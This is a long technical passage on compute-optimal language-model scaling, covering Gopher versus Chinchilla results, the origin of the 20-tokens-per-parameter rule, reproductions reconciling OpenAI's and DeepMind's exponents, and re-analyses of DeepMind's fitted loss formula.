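Gopher scored higher than Chinchilla on four of the 57 MMLU subjects: college mathematics (37.0 to 32.0 percent), econometrics (43.0 to 38.6), moral scenarios (40.2 to 36.5) and formal logic (35.7 to 33.3). The two models tied on machine learning and medical genetics, and Chinchilla scored higher on the other 51. Neither model was far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on the four subjects where Gopher led, so its lead there probably means little.

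Gopher's wins on BIG-bench are harder to dismiss, even though Chinchilla scored about 11 points higher on average. Gopher won by wide margins on detecting dark humour (83.1 percent to 66.2) and on "crash blossoms", or newspaper headlines that can be misread (63.6 to 47.6). It also did better on mathematical induction and on a test of logical arguments.

Two weeks after the paper came out, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) discussed PaLM, a new model with 540 billion parameters trained on 768 billion tokens, in a post on DeepMind's website titled *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*. PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, but it beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks because it used about five times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best use of PaLM's compute would have been to train a model of 140 billion parameters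 on 3 trillion tokens. Later that year, the paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, under the same title as the post.

### Other differences between the two models

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and training text. DeepMind also replaced Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into adjustments of the parameters, with a variant called AdamW, and stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training. Hoffmann and colleagues tested these two changes together on a model of 680 million parameters, and the new setup clearly did better. In separate tests on models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW trailed Adam for about the first 80 percent of training and then finished ahead.

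Retraining Gopher at its original size with the new setup would therefore probably have narrowed Chinchilla's lead. Nobody ran that experiment, so the paper doesn't show how much of the lead came from the optimiser and how much from the better split of compute.

The tokenizer also changed slightly. It shared about 94 percent of its vocabulary with Gopher's, and the team found that the new version helped particularly with mathematics and chemistry. Books rose from 27 to 30 percent of the training text, while web pages from DeepMind's crawl fell from 48 to 45 percent. These changes look minor, but their effect at full scale is unknown.

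The extra training text also raises the risk of leakage, where passages from a test appear in the training data. DeepMind's team acknowledged that leakage might inflate Chinchilla's scores on tests of how well a model predicts text, and put more weight on benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered it less concerning.

Their results on the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text, give some reason for that caution. Chinchilla beat Gopher on all 19 subsets that had scores for both models. Its largest gain was on books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works, where it needed 16 percent fewer bits to encode each byte of text. On two other collections of books, it improved by only 4 and 5 percent. Chinchilla trained on roughly 420 billion tokens from books and Gopher on about 80 billion, so Chinchilla may well have seen more of the Gutenberg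 books before the test. But extra training could also help more with some kinds of books than with others.

These differences do not affect the IsoFLOP curves, which compare models trained in the same way, so the case for equal scaling does not depend on Chinchilla. Chinchilla adds evidence that the advantage of a smaller model trained on more text persists at a compute budget about 190 times the largest IsoFLOP budget.

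That evidence comes from only two large runs. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost, and had no comparable tests at intermediate scales. The comparison shows that 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 280 billion, but it doesn't identify the optimal size. The result would have been the same if the optimum had been 40 billion, or somewhat more than 70 billion.

Gopher was also smaller than OpenAI's law would have made it. Scaling up from 4.68 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOP with an exponent of 0.73 gives about 480 billion parameters at Gopher's compute, and Gopher had 280 billion. Its loss to Chinchilla is therefore only indirect evidence against OpenAI's law, because it shows that even 280 billion parameters was too many.

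### Where "20 tokens per parameter" comes from

The three analyses produced similar results for small models but different results for large ones. The table shows how many training tokens Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, using each analysis, for compute-optimal models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Envelope of training curves | IsoFLOP curves | Loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion |
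| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

The estimates of the optimal number of training tokens diverge as models grow. At a billion parameters, the highest estimate is about a third above the lowest. At 67 billion, the loss formula gives 4.1 trillion tokens and the envelope gives 1.5 trillion. At a trillion parameters, the estimates differ by more than a factor of four.

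Small differences between the exponents add up as compute grows. The number of tokens per parameter grows as C^(b − a), where C is compute, b is the exponent for tokens and a is the exponent for parameters. In the envelope analysis, the two exponents are equal, so the ratio stays almost the same at every scale. In the loss formula, b exceeds a by about 0.09, so the ratio rises by half with every hundredfold increase in compute.

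DeepMind's team noticed the divergence and attributed it to curvature in the data. When they fitted separate lines to the lower, middle and upper thirds of the envelope, the slopes differed, with the best model size growing more slowly at higher compute. Their fitting method treated many of the smaller runs as outliers, which gave the larger runs more influence over the formula and would push its predictions towards smaller models. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced most of the discrepancy to the search stopping too early. The curvature is a separate observation, and DeepMind's team took it as a sign that even their estimates of the best size might be too high for very large budgets.

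The rule of 20 tokens per parameter simplifies these results. Equal exponents are consistent with any fixed ratio, including 5 or 100. The number 20 comes from the envelope's estimates, which stay between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, and from Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The IsoFLOP estimates rise from 20 at a billion parameters to about 26 at a trillion. For a model of GPT-3's size, the paper's table gives 3.7 trillion tokens (21 per parameter), while its text gives 4.2 trillion (24 per parameter).

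DeepMind's experiments also do not precisely determine the best number of tokens per parameter. For Gopher's compute, the loss formula favors a 40-billion-parameter model trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the formula's general recommendation at about 70. But by the same formula, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter has a loss only 0.003 higher. That difference is about as large as the variation between identical 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on different samples of text, so DeepMind might have struggled to tell which model was better even if it had trained both.

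Many accounts now treat the ratio as a rule. Besiroglu and colleagues call it the "rule of thumb" behind Chinchilla, and *Agentic Large Language Models* writes it as D ≈ 20N, stressing that it is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. The ratio also depends on how the tokenizer divides text. DeepMind used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With a larger vocabulary, each token typically covers more text, so 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of the same size more text to train on.

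## Reproductions that explain the disagreement

DeepMind's experiments showed that OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 was too high, but it took longer to explain how a careful study had arrived at it. Hoffmann and colleagues offered two reasons in 2022. First, OpenAI set the learning-rate schedule in most of its runs for about 130 billion tokens. Losses measured partway through, while the learning rate was still high, were worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Second, OpenAI's models were small. In DeepMind's data the best model size grew more slowly at high compute, so a line fitted only to small models would be too steep.

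Later papers mostly repeated the first explanation. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the evidence for it was incomplete. DeepMind's team had shown that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes which model size is best. If the mismatch raised the loss of every model at a given budget by the same amount, the best size would not change.

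Even the direction of the effect is unclear. With compute fixed, the larger of two models trains on fewer tokens and so stops earlier in the long schedule. A penalty for stopping early would therefore tend to make large models look worse. But the exponent depends on how that penalty changes as compute grows, and finding that out takes an experiment.

### Leaving out the embeddings

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked for the cause of the disagreement in how the two teams counted parameters. OpenAI left embedding parameters out of N, and therefore out of its compute figure, 6ND, while DeepMind included them in both.

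The difference matters because embeddings grow much more slowly than the rest of a model. Their number rises only in proportion to the model's width. A transformer with l layers of width d has about 12ld² other parameters, and developers usually add layers as they add width. If they double both, the model gets eight times as many other parameters but only twice as many embedding parameters. The embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of everything else:

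N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

Here N excludes the embeddings, as OpenAI's parameter count did, and ω depends on the vocabulary and the ratio of width to depth. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to DeepMind's published list of models, letting the exponent vary, and got an ω of about 47,500 and an exponent of 0.34, close to the expected 1/3.

They then rewrote DeepMind's loss formula in OpenAI's terms:

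L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/(C/6N)^β

The penalty for limited size still depends on the total number of parameters, but C is now OpenAI's compute figure, which is smaller because it leaves out the embeddings. The token count C/(6N) stays the same because leaving them out shrinks N and C by the same factor.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best N for each C, as in the earlier example, but the relationship is no longer a power law, so it is a curve on logarithmic axes. The curve's slope at any point is the exponent a researcher would measure using models of about that size. The slope is β/(α/3 + β) for very small models and the familiar β/(α + β) for very large ones. If α and β are equal, these slopes are three quarters and one half.

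In between, the slope rises above both. The table shows slopes calculated from the expression Pearce and Song derived, with the constants Besiroglu and colleagues fitted.

| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as a share of all parameters | Local exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
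| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |

The slope is well above one half across most of the range of model sizes that OpenAI studied. Most of DeepMind's models were large enough that how parameters were counted made little difference.

To get a single exponent for OpenAI's range, Pearce and Song used the formula to generate learning curves for 20 imaginary models, ranging in size from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. They fitted a line to the lower envelope of these curves, as DeepMind had done with real curves. The slope was 0.78 with Besiroglu's constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones. So even if DeepMind's law were exactly right, a team that measured small models in OpenAI's way would have reported roughly OpenAI's exponent.

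However, the calculation extrapolates DeepMind's formula a long way. The smallest model on DeepMind's list has 44 million parameters, and about 14 of the 20 imaginary models are smaller.

Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on 262 or 524 million tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books. Each model saw only 16 tokens of context. For each size, they tried four constant learning rates and kept the best. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

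These models are an extreme case. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, embedding vectors of just 16 numbers each take up 0.8 million parameters, so the smallest model must have consisted almost entirely of embeddings. The result confirms that the choice of parameter count can change the exponent this much, but not that it had as large an effect in OpenAI's much larger models.

The same small models allowed a direct test of DeepMind's explanation. Counting all parameters, Pearce and Song compared four ways of setting the learning rate:

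| Learning rate | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| One rate for all models, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best rate, one cosine decay per model (OpenAI's approach) | 0.46 |
| Best rate, six run lengths per model, each with its own decay (DeepMind's approach) | 0.49 |

Switching from OpenAI's learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's slightly raised the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, whereas DeepMind's explanation required it to fall. Choosing a suitable learning rate for each model made a larger difference than changing the decay did.

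The different counts also account for most of a second disagreement, about how fast loss falls with compute. Before correcting for batch size, OpenAI's team found that loss fell as C^−0.057. DeepMind's formula implies that the part of the loss above its minimum falls as C^−0.155 or C^−0.178, depending on the constants. Pearce and Song used the formula to generate losses for models in OpenAI's range, left out the embeddings, and fitted OpenAI's kind of curve, which has no minimum. They found that loss fell as C^−0.066 or C^−0.069.

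### Rerunning OpenAI's experiment

Porian and colleagues repeated OpenAI's experiment and corrected one thing at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. One of their two datasets, OpenWebText2, resembles the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used. The other, RefinedWeb, is a much larger collection of web pages and resembles about half of DeepMind's training mix. The models had a newer design, based on Meta's Llama, but the batch size, warmup and decay followed OpenAI's. The team used an IsoFLOP curve to find the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets.

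The first target was an exponent of 0.88 rather than 0.73. OpenAI had measured 0.88 before adjusting for the critical batch size, and the figure appears in a chart in the 2020 paper. The table shows the exponent after each correction. Each row includes the corrections above it, except where noted.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
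| Counting the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The last column shows how much the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied across the budgets. With OpenAI's method, the ratio appeared to fall from more than 1,500 at the smallest budget to about 8 at the largest. With all the faults corrected, it stayed almost constant, as DeepMind's law predicts.

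The largest correction was to count the last layer's compute. Looking up a token's embedding at the start of the model takes almost no compute, but the last layer has to compare the model's final vector with a vector for every item in the vocabulary, which accounts for most of a small model's compute. OpenAI's models probably used the same matrix for both steps, and Porian and colleagues suggest that this may be why OpenAI left the last layer out of its compute figure. In the reproduction, leaving it out understated the smallest model's compute by 94 percent and the largest model's by 8 percent.

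The next factor was OpenAI's warmup, which lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At low compute budgets, small models should have finished training by then, but to get past the warmup they had to train on far more text than would otherwise have been best. Because the best token count started too high, it grew only slowly once budgets were large enough to avoid this problem, and almost all of the extra compute appeared to belong in a larger model.

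Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warmup of one token per parameter. In a separate check, they trained a 108-million-parameter model on 2.1 billion tokens. Its loss was 3.53 with the new warmup and 3.59 with one 16 times longer, which used a similar number of tokens to OpenAI's warmup.

They then tested DeepMind's explanation by giving every run a cosine decay that ended when the run did. This doubled the compute the experiment needed, since each budget now required its own runs, and lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. None of the best runs at these budgets used more than 10 billion tokens, by which point OpenAI's schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent. The models being compared had therefore all trained at a nearly constant rate, which may be why the missing decay barely affected their ranking.

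The remaining gap came from the optimiser's settings. With OpenAI's batches of half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues searched for better settings with 642 small training runs and fitted trends to the results. The trend gave a batch of about 41,000 tokens for their smallest model and about 1.3 million for their largest. Small batches give noisier gradients, so they also needed a higher β₂, which makes the optimiser average past gradients over more steps. These changes brought the exponent on RefinedWeb to 0.497. The fitted line, extended to Chinchilla's compute, gives a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

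This final version used a constant learning rate, so DeepMind's exponent does not depend on matching the decay to the length of each training run. Decay did lower the loss substantially, and by more as compute grew, so DeepMind was right that it improves the models but mostly wrong about how it affects the allocation. The explanation was partly right if DeepMind meant the whole schedule, including the warmup, but Porian and colleagues think DeepMind meant the decay, since that was the only part it varied in its test.

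### From 0.72 to 0.50

The table starts from an exponent of 0.88, but OpenAI published 0.73 as its allocation rule after correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues therefore ran another version that kept their tuned settings but restored the two other faults, the uncounted last layer and the long warmup. This gave an exponent of 0.717, close to OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's batch-size correction thus seems to have lowered the exponent about as much as tuning the optimiser settings for each model would have. If so, the last layer and the warmup explain nearly all of the gap between the published exponent and DeepMind's. The optimiser settings explain why the exponent was even higher before the correction.

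This may also be why OpenAI's follow-up on images, video and mathematics seemed to confirm the rule. Porian and colleagues note that the follow-up counted compute the same way and used the same long warmup, while tuning the settings of its smaller models, and that they got a similar exponent when they reproduced those features. However, the last layer takes less compute when the vocabulary is small, so its contribution should vary with the kind of data.

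Porian and colleagues searched for better settings using only models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased their results towards that ratio, DeepMind's answer. To check, they used losses from earlier in the same runs to estimate what ideal settings for other ratios would have achieved. This changed the exponent by less than 0.032, moving it away from OpenAI's value. They also tested their scaling law on a larger run, with about three times the highest compute budget in the fit, and the loss matched the predicted trend.

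Their results make it unlikely that the choice of training text caused the disagreement. Researchers at DeepSeek had suggested that cleaner data favours larger models, so a difference in data quality could have contributed. But the reproduction's two datasets, one of which closely resembles OpenAI's, gave similar exponents at every step.

### How the two accounts fit together

Both studies support DeepMind's exponent and find that learning rate decay has little effect on it. They also agree that OpenAI's largest single error was leaving something out of its count. Pearce and Song say that it left out the embeddings, while Porian and colleagues say that it left out the last layer's compute. If OpenAI's models used the same matrix for the embeddings and the last layer, these are nearly the same omission.

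The two studies disagree about how much the count explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, OpenAI's count alone is enough to raise the exponent from 0.50 to OpenAI's 0.73 or slightly more. In the reproduction, correcting the count lowered the exponent by 0.13 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other, and the warmup accounted for another 0.10. Pearce and Song mention the different warmups only as one of several factors that probably mattered less.

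The reproduction is better evidence here than the simulation. It trained real models at roughly OpenAI's scale, with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiments. The simulation assumes that DeepMind's formula holds for models thousands of times smaller than any used to fit it, and it cannot reveal a problem with the warmup because the formula has no term for warmup. But the simulation does isolate one cause and show, from published figures alone, why that cause would bend the curve.

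Neither study can determine exactly how much of the error each fault caused, because OpenAI has not released its original losses. The 2020 paper does contain enough information to show that both faults affected the data. One of its models had 2 layers with a width of 128, or about 390,000 parameters by OpenAI's count. That count excluded the last layer, which had another 6.4 million parameters with a vocabulary of 50,257, so the true compute was about 17 times the recorded figure. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 48 layers, the same omission understated compute by only about 5 percent.

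The evidence for the warmup's effect is in OpenAI's fit for the best number of training steps. After the batch-size correction, the fit gives 5,400 steps at one petaFLOP-day and about 3,800 at a hundred-thousandth of that budget. The warmup alone took 3,000 steps. Even the smallest models would have to train past the warmup to do well, so its fixed length could explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed hardly any more steps.

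More compute would have reduced all of these problems. As models grow, the last layer takes up a negligible share of the computation, 3,000 steps becomes a reasonable warmup, and the optimiser's settings matter less. DeepMind's second reason, that OpenAI's models were too small, was therefore closer to the truth than its explanation about the schedule. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 experiments with small models also support the point about tuning.

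Pearce and Song found that later scaling studies were split between the two conventions for counting parameters and compute, so their exponents are not always comparable. They recommend counting all parameters and all compute.

### Whether the error was visible in 2020

A careful reader of the 2020 paper could have found both faults. Kaplan and colleagues listed the last layer's compute in a table of the model's operations, then left it out of the total. They also reported the length of the warmup and the fitted number of steps, which are uncomfortably close. Their batch-size correction changed the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, which suggests that the exponent depended heavily on how they had trained the small models.

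It would have been hard to see that these details undermined the allocation rule. Leaving out the embeddings gave cleaner trends for models trained close to convergence, but it distorted the comparison at fixed compute.

The error wasn't visible in the quality of the fit either. Porian and colleagues' line with the wrong exponent explained at least 99.8 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size on both datasets, about as much as their corrected line. In their chart of loss against compute, the errors in loss and compute nearly cancelled, so the curve lay almost on top of the corrected one. The long warmup and large batches made small models' losses too high, while omitting the last layer from the count made their compute look too low.

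No one in 2020 could have repeated Pearce and Song's calculation as it stands, because it starts from the loss formula that DeepMind published in 2022. Measuring the error would have required training more models, which a well-funded laboratory could have afforded. Each of the reproduction's experiments with a fixed schedule took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what one full-length run of OpenAI's largest model required. The search for better optimiser settings used slightly more compute than one such experiment.

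The researchers who did this work in 2024, however, already had DeepMind's result. They knew that OpenAI's exponent was probably wrong, in which direction and by about how much, so they could keep correcting the method until the two laws agreed. Researchers in 2020 would first have needed a reason to doubt a rule that fitted its data almost perfectly.

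## Re-analyses of DeepMind's fits

Porian and colleagues supported DeepMind's exponent with new training runs. Other researchers have re-examined DeepMind's own runs to check whether Hoffmann and colleagues analysed them correctly. The answer depends on which of DeepMind's claims is being tested: that the best model size and token count grow at equal rates, that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, or that loss follows the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, a formula that predicts losses badly can still have its minimum at the right model size.

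### Recovering the data from a chart

Of DeepMind's three analyses, the one that fitted a loss formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues set out to refit that formula. They recovered the losses from a chart in DeepMind's paper that plots each run's model size against its training compute and shows the loss by colour. They converted the chart to SVG, a format that stores each point's position and colour as text, and matched the colours to the scale beside the chart.

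That scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01, roughly four times the variation DeepMind measured between repeated runs. The axis for model size has no tick marks, so the sizes are slightly uncertain too. The team recovered 245 runs out of more than 400. Five of them, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, had losses up to 70 percent higher than those of other runs with similar compute. The team could not explain these losses and left the five runs out of its main fit.

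It otherwise kept DeepMind's formula, measure of error and starting values. The table compares the two sets of constants.

| Constant | DeepMind | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for model size, β/(α + β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

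B changed the most, but its standard error is so large that the change means little by itself. The significant differences are in E and β. With the higher β, the two penalties shrink at nearly the same rate, so the best model size and token count grow at almost the same rate. At Gopher's compute, the new constants give a best model of about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, instead of 40 billion and 2.4 trillion. The formula now agrees with the other two analyses and with Chinchilla's actual size and token count.

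Missing runs probably don't explain the difference. If the recovered runs are a random sample of DeepMind's, the chance of fitting constants this far from the published ones is below 10^−48.

### Why the published intervals were too narrow

DeepMind had reported an 80 percent confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the formula's model-size exponent. From the recovered data, Besiroglu's team estimated an interval about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. An interval as narrow as DeepMind's would therefore require about 2,500 times as many runs, or some 600,000, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

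After the team published its first version, a lead author of DeepMind's paper explained that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best constants. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step until further steps no longer noticeably improve the fit. DeepMind had averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The same fault produced the narrow interval. To measure the uncertainty, DeepMind refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, but each refit stopped close to where it had started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

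*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this formula is particularly prone to the problem. Near the best fit, a small change in either exponent alters the error a great deal, but a change in A or B hardly alters it. A program can therefore settle on the exponents and stop while A and B are still wrong. In one simulated example, the error was 3.5 × 10^11 times more sensitive in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The paper avoids this by searching only over α and β, and using ordinary least squares to calculate the best E, A and B exactly for each pair of exponents. In the same example, this reduced that ratio to about 11.

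Readers of other scaling studies would often struggle to spot such a fault. According to Czech and colleagues, *(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that over half did not fully specify how they had fitted their laws. Some left out the optimiser, the measure of error or the starting values, all of which can affect the result.

### Equal growth

The refitted exponent of 0.51 depends on leaving out the five unusual runs. With them included, Besiroglu's team got an α of 0.345 and a β of 0.452. These values give an exponent for model size of 0.57, though the team's appendix still lists it as 0.512. Czech and colleagues also got 0.57, from 217 of the recovered runs. They kept only runs below 10^21 FLOP, which would not have excluded the five unusual runs because those used about 10^19 FLOP.

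With an exponent of 0.57, the best number of tokens per parameter falls by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. At Gopher's compute, the constants from Czech and colleagues give a model of about 125 billion parameters trained on 770 billion tokens, or about 6 tokens per parameter.

There is a good case for leaving out the five runs, because a smooth power law may not describe a model that has barely begun to learn. The most extreme run used 10^19 FLOP to train a model of nearly 7 billion parameters on about 245 million tokens, or 0.036 tokens per parameter. For the same reason, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, excluded the ten runs with the least text when they fitted the same data. They used separate terms for the width and depth of the models, and their exponents imply that the best model size grows as about C^0.53.

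The formula therefore gives an exponent from 0.51 to 0.57, depending on how one treats a few lopsided runs. DeepMind's envelope and IsoFLOP analyses, which did not use the formula, gave 0.50 and 0.49, and Porian's reproduction gave about 0.50 from separate runs. All of these are well below OpenAI's 0.73. Equal growth is a well-supported approximation, but the exponent could be a few hundredths above or below 0.5.

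A further doubt concerned DeepMind's parameter counts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculated the size of all 50 models in DeepMind's appendix from their widths, depths and other dimensions. The standard formula disagreed with the listed size every time, by 3.6 to 15.2 percent. A version that counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four matched 44 of the 50. (Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones.)

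The discrepancy made little difference. Refitting the loss formula with each of the three sets of counts gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter with each tenfold rise in compute, and it was steadiest with the standard formula's counts.

The same study then altered the parameter counts to see what errors would have changed the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the best ratio but not the exponent for growth. Adding the same number of parameters to every model also changes the exponent, because it changes small models by a larger proportion than big ones. Adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters moved α between 0.20 and 0.48. With β near 0.37, that would move the exponent for model size between about 0.65 and 0.43. The high end comes from subtracting parameters, much as OpenAI did when it left out the embeddings.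 But 40 million is nearly the size of DeepMind's smallest model, so an error that large in its counts is implausible. These tests all use the recovered losses, so they would not reveal errors in those losses.

### Why a parabola misses the minimum

The IsoFLOP analysis also has a weakness. It fits a parabola to the curve of loss against model size, but a parabola rises equally on both sides of its lowest point, and the real curve usually does not.

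This follows from the loss formula. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size for its budget. The two penalties balance at w = 0, which lets one write the loss along an IsoFLOP curve as

L = E + K × (e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β)

where K depends on the budget but not on w. The first exponential is the penalty for limited size and the second is the penalty for limited text. The curve is symmetric only if α and β are equal. If α is larger, the loss rises more steeply for models that are too small than for those that are too large.

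Suppose a developer trains three models with the same compute budget. One is the best size for that budget, one is an eighth as large, and one is eight times as large. The table shows how much higher the losses of the smallest and largest models are than that of the best-sized one, and where a parabola through all three points reaches its minimum.

| α and β | Smallest model, above minimum | Largest model, above minimum | Parabola's best size |
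|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 and 0.31 | 1.39 K | 1.39 K | correct |
| 0.34 and 0.28 (DeepMind's) | 1.45 K | 1.33 K | 4% too large |
| 0.465 and 0.155 | 1.73 K | 1.12 K | 25% too large |

The parabola's lowest point shifts towards the side where the loss rises more gently, even though the best model is one of the three. This example has no noise, so repeating the runs would not correct the shift.

Czech and colleagues simulated the effect with 15 model sizes at each budget. With DeepMind's exponents, the error in the best token count was 0.3 percent when the sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, and 5.1 percent when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. The percentage error is the same at every budget, so it changes the estimated ratio of tokens to parameters but not the growth exponent.

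The fitted exponent is wrong if the developer's guess at the best model size gets steadily worse as budgets grow. The models at larger budgets then lie mostly on one side of the minimum, which tilts the fitted line. In simulations that combined this drift with very unequal exponents, the predicted token count at 10^24 FLOP was up to 35 percent off. Czech and colleagues see signs of off-centre sampling in the published curves from DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, but they could not measure the resulting errors precisely. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that the parabolas overestimate the best token count by about 60 percent, enough to waste 6.5 percent of the training compute.

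They also fitted parabolas to the recovered DeepMind runs. At Chinchilla's budget, the resulting choice would have wasted 38 percent of the compute, judged by a direct fit of the loss formula. Removing off-centre points and budgets with too little curvature cut this to 12.5 percent. Both figures assume the direct fit is correct, even though its exponent depends heavily on a few unusual runs. Still, the parabolas and the formula can disagree substantially on the same data, and much of the disagreement comes from where the runs were placed.

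### The ratio of 20

To find the best ratio of tokens to parameters, a developer has to train models at several different ratios. This is the subject of Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. If every model gets k tokens per parameter, and α and β are equal, the loss formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

If α equals β and every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the runs determine only the sum A + B/20^α, not A and B separately. With α at 0.35, for example, setting A to 400 and B to 1,000 gives practically the same losses as setting A to 200 and B to 1,570. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), which is about 14 in the first case and 360 in the second. When α and β differ slightly, the data can in principle separate A from B, but a little noise is enough to spoil the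 estimate.

Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether a planned set of tokens-per-parameter ratios is spread widely enough. At the precision they chose, training at ratios of 20 and 400 passes, while 20 and 100 fails. Of the 24 published designs they could reconstruct, 11 passed. DeepMind's passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.036 to 341, although the lowest ratios come from the runs that Besiroglu's team left out. A design that passes can separate A from B reasonably well, but its fitted constants may still be inaccurate.

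Their experiments used models of 5 to 77 million parameters. In one design, they trained models at 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the other, they crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text. Laws fitted to the crossed design predicted the losses of held-out models better in 97.3 percent of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the two designs gave growth exponents of 0.36 and 0.68 for model size, so a poor design can greatly distort the allocation rule. The advantage was much less clear in training runs that other groups had released. Across ten such collections, the more varied selections of runs did better in only half the comparisons at the same target precision.

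DeepMind's best ratio of training tokens to parameters is still uncertain. Besiroglu's team found that at 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Those limits correspond to models of about 2 trillion and 650 billion parameters, respectively.

Liu and Gore got a higher ratio from the same data. They argue that the exponents of scaling laws follow from general features of transformers, so that only the coefficients vary with the data and the design of the model. Their formula is

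L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where m is the model's width and ℓ its number of layers. They attribute the exponent of one third to softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. In their account, the width term arises because a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and the depth term arises because the layers average out each other's errors. Because the parameter count grows as m²ℓ, the last two terms together shrink as N^(−1/3) if width and depth are in the best proportion. Size and text then have the same exponent, and equal growth follows.

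Because the formula assumes that model size and training data grow at the same rate, the fit is not independent evidence that they do. Liu and Gore also ran a looser check, in which they grouped the recovered runs by compute (C) and estimated the best model size in each group. Across seven groups, the best size grew as C^0.51.

Their coefficients give a best ratio of 36.4 tokens per parameter, with a standard deviation of 2.1. When they fitted the same runs with a single term for model size instead of terms for width and depth, the coefficients implied a ratio of about 24. The ratio depends on the cube of the coefficients, so a 14 percent difference in the coefficient for size changes it by half. The higher figure also assumes that each model has the ideal proportions, but DeepMind's models were only near them. The standard deviation of 2.1 doesn't account for the choice of terms or the assumption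 about proportions.

The method gave different ratios for other models: about 21 tokens per parameter for Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs, and 60, with an uncertainty of 38, for a family of public models called Pythia. A ratio of 20 is thus a reasonable estimate for models like DeepMind's, but it isn't universal. An error in the ratio also wastes little compute. By the refitted formula, the best split could match the loss from training at 36 tokens per parameter with Chinchilla's compute while using about 4 percent less compute.

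### The exact formula

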